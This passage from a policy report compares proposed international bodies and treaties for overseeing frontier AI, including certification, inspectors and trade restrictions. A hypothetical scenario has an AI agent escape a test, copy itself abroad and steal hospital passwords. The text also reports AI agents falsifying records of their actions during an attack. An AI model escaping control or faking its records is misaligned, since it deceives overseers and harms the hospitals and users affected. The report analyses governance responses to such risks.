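The proposals backed by governments are much vaguer. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (website of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

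The statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiations, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Even if the UN built the institution exactly as described, its strongest power would be to call a meeting, and only over a sufficiently capable model. A break-in by a less capable model would not trigger anything. The Australian prime minister's office already knew of the Medicare breach when he signed, so he had a reason to want shared incident reporting.

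Canada wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and has no power over any bank. But each year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose collapse would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly name the models that need the strictest safeguards and leave national regulators to impose those safeguards.

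Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more hands-on role for the board, which would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what their developers intend, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, a Canadian Press report from 22 September. Solomon did not explain who would hold back a model that failed. Tests before release would also come too late for incidents like those of the summer, which happened while the developers were still running their own tests.

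### Treaties with inspectors

Some researchers think certification is too weak for the worst risks. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the IAIO would only require a licence. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so nobody could legally train a model large enough to reach that threshold.

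Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor. By the formula above, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach the training limit, so a secret cluster below that size would be of little use to someone trying to break the rules. The draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Such research is much harder to police than hardware because a few people can do it with notebooks and a small computer.

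AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how inspectors inside a laboratory could question employees, examine the hardware, and have AI agents search the company's records for signs of a violation. The essay compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. That seems right for large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but an incident in a test environment would be easier to hide. Trager writes that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack found a way to falsify the records of their actions, which would also have misled an inspector who relied on those records.

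If a state broke the agreement, the other parties could respond with anything from trade sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, force. The threat of these responses might well deter a small country. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so they are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres and would have to rely on lesser penalties to deter each other.

The Dutch campaigner Otto Barten and two colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in a 2025 paper. Developers could continue training above a computing threshold, but they would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. This would let the bodies that detect a danger also stop it. Today's institutes have no such power, so each country would first have to pass a law requiring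 developers to obey them.

| Proposal | Who detects | Who must act | By when | If that state does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | National regulators, or IAIO staff if invited | Home state | "Timely" | It loses certification and trade |
| AI stability organisation | Cloud providers and developers | Home state | Not fixed | Members refuse to trade AI with it |
| Belfield's agency | National regulators, with agency monitoring | Home state | Not fixed | It cannot import advanced chips |
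| Wagman's FATF model | Expert panels | Companies and states | When agreed warning signs appear | Rising costs |
| Leaders' Call | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | States meet |
| Canada's board | Testers, before release | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Superintelligence agreement | Inspectors and chip tracking | Home state | Depends on the parties | Sanctions, sabotage or force |
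| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes | The developer | When an audit finds unacceptable risk | Not settled |

### A hidden incident under two designs

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test, copies itself to rented servers abroad and steals passwords from a hospital chain. The engineers delete the copies they can find and tell nobody. Their government finds out shortly before an election, and the developer is the country's best-known company, so the minister only orders a review. The hospitals need a warning, and the tests need to stop until the developer can contain its agents.

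The first timeline below assumes Trager's proposed organisation with automatic trade restrictions, and uses ICAO's time limits for requests and for urgent concerns. The second assumes a treaty with inspectors living on site, a government deadline roughly like the one AMLA sets, and a council that votes on a response agreed beforehand. Everything else in both timelines is an optimistic guess.

| Step | Certification | Treaty with inspectors |
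|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the company notices | Day 30: a foreign cloud provider reports a strange account | Day 3: an inspector finds a gap in the records |
| The body establishes the facts | Day 60: the government uses its full month to reply, and says it is looking into the matter | Day 13: the body issues its finding |
| The government's time runs out | Day 90: a committee confirms the concern, the government's evidence falls short, and the body alerts members | Day 27 |
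| Other states act | Day 120: trade restrictions begin | Day 55: the council has voted and sanctions begin |
| The government gives in | Day 150 | Day 85 |
| Outsiders confirm the fix | Day 164 | Day 99 |

The inspectors save 65 days, nearly all before any other state acts, because they see the problem sooner and don't have to ask a reluctant government what happened. After that, the two designs take almost the same time, since both wait for foreign pressure to change a minister's mind. Under the treaty, that wait takes 58 of the 99 days.

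A national law requiring the developer to obey the inspectors would remove the minister from the process, as the conditional treaty would. The inspectors could then give the order on day 13, and if the developer took three days to comply, the tests would stop on day 16. This is the easiest improvement in the exercise, but a parliament would have to pass the law before anything went wrong.

Certification could also go much worse than the table shows. If each member decided for itself whether to restrict trade, some might move as quickly as Japan did against Thailand's airlines and others as slowly as the United States, which took 256 days. With a year of observation, which the FATF allows, the restrictions could not begin before day 425, and in the meantime the thieves would still have the passwords. If the developer had used its own servers instead of a cloud provider's, perhaps nobody outside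 would have noticed.

The timelines also assume that the home state depends more on its trading partners than they do on its AI. If the home state were the United States or China, the certification process might stop on day 75, when a committee would have to confirm a concern about one of the organisation's most powerful members.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States has publicly rejected the idea. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Business Today's *Poorly managed AI poses existential risk* reports that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the same meeting for verifiable international limits. President Trump has called the demands for regulation the product of a conspiracy.

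The administration prefers promises from companies. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who worked at CFIUS, the government committee that vets foreign investment in American firms, compares the White House Accord with the agreements that CFIUS negotiates. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls, and the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly. American officials know how to write a binding agreement with a company, but they chose not to write one for the Accord.

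The United States sometimes uses access to AI as leverage. After the June order that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models, the G7 discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, still use them, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. In effect, the United States would certify which foreigners could have access. An international safety body could offer similar access as a reward for good regulation, but the United States already decides by itself who gets the models and has little reason to give that decision to the body.

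Behind this is the fear that restraint would let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the fear is exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They learn from American models and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If American developers delayed each new model by six months for safety testing, Chinese developers would also wait about six months for something new to learn from. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

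The argument looks fairly good for delaying releases but weaker for a full pause, since Chinese developers can also learn from published research, stolen secrets and their own work. If it is right, the United States could regulate without waiting for a treaty. That removes an excuse for doing nothing, but also one of the arguments for an international body.

In July 2026 China announced the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with 38 countries, to help developing countries build and use AI. China's premier had suggested it at a Shanghai conference a year earlier, with a headquarters in that city, according to ASPI's *Whose rules for AI?* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, a column whose author oversaw UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, calls WAICO a turning point, though not the one the world needs. Its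 Bengali version, in Prothom Alo, adds that all the founders are partners in China's Belt and Road investment programme, and that WAICO will also invest in infrastructure and transfer technology.

WAICO could exist alongside a safety regulator but could not replace one. There is a risk that it would supply a country that a safety body had listed. An export ban hurts only if nobody else will sell, and a government cut off from American models could turn to Chinese ones, many of which are free to download. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned technological cliques that preserve some powers' lead. His complaint had some basis, since EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that in November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks against risks involving China. Countries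 that could withhold chip-making equipment on safety grounds are already organising around rivalry with China, so Beijing would have reason to see a safety listing as part of that rivalry.

Governments have not all chosen a side. Kazakhstan's president was on the guest list for the Shanghai conference in July and signed the leaders' Call in September. Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control, and Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed to introduce joint safeguards. Wagman thinks a deal between the two could start there, since neither gains from AI that escapes control or helps people make biological weapons.

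#### The two largest home states

Trager estimates that the United States and China hold more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power. He would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but exempt neither from the rules. They probably would not join without the seats, but consensus would let each of them block a finding against itself, much as a few friendly governments can keep a country off the FATF's lists. A possible compromise is to let both vote on standards but not on findings about their own regulators.

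Trager thinks the organisation would be worth starting even without the United States and China, because it would reduce the risk from other countries, and American and Chinese companies would have to follow its rules to keep access to customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. It is plausible that companies would comply to keep customers, since OpenAI changed ChatGPT for Italy alone. The threat to supplies is much less plausible. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and it is hard to imagine it refusing to make American chips because a committee judged an American safety law inadequate. Restricting supplies would work best against middle-sized countries, which have few frontier developers.

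### Who pays for a trade ban

A trade restriction also hurts the country that imposes it. Hospitals, banks and programmers that rely on a foreign model would lose access to it or have to switch to a worse one, and they would complain to their own government. Airline bans are easier to impose because passengers can usually take another airline.

Trager and colleagues reply that trade is the effective tool. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties failed to produce their intended effects and that those on trade and finance did best. This evidence has the same flaw that Downs and colleagues found in the record of treaty compliance, which is that governments may have put strong enforcement into treaties they already wanted to keep.

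Members could cut the cost by imposing narrower restrictions. They could start with new contracts, as the American rating system starts with new flights, so that nobody loses a service they already use. They could also ban only the listed country's newest models. A narrow restriction puts less pressure on the home government (a lower F in the deterrence formula), but governments are more likely to impose it (a higher q).

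Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a member to treat one member's goods worse than another's, with exceptions for protecting human life and national security. A ban that followed an independent finding and applied to every country with the same failing would be easier to defend than one based only on a government's own judgment.

### Secrets and speed

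Inspectors looking for violations can also learn trade secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and they see the same danger in AI. This is a large part of their case for having national regulators deal with the companies, since only American officials would then look inside American laboratories. The drawback is delay, such as the month the body in the scenario spent waiting for the government's reply. A treaty could bring in inspectors from neutral countries, or have AI agents read the records and pass on only what looks suspicious. Someone would have to check those agents, particularly if they belonged to the company under inspection.

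A certificate would cover the regulator, so a new model would not need a new one, just as a new aircraft does not require ICAO to audit a country again. Another complaint, that certification takes years while developers release new models every few months, is therefore partly mistaken. The standards can also change quickly. Trager points out that the FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

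The complaint is fair when a certified regulator does a bad job. Members would keep trusting the certificate until the next review, and in the scenario even an urgent procedure left the country's certificate intact until day 90. Certification can show which governments are worth relying on, but something faster has to deal with the individual developer. Trager accepts part of this, conceding that his organisation could not match the checks in nuclear arms control or stop a secret government programme without chip tracking and on-site inspections. He presents his organisation as groundwork for a treaty that could.

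### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

None of these bodies existed. The IAIO, the superintelligence agreement and the conditional treaty were still researchers' designs, and the proposal for Trager's stability organisation was a few days old. PYMNTS reported that more than 30 political leaders had joined the leaders' Call by the end of October, but the institution it mentions was still an idea for UN members to explore.

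Canada's government was working on its proposed board. Solomon had raised it with the other G7 countries and convened a meeting of G20 ministers on AI safety in September. On 3 December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, he told reporters that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". He did not answer directly when they asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The next large meeting scheduled was the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, where LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive with red lines already agreed.
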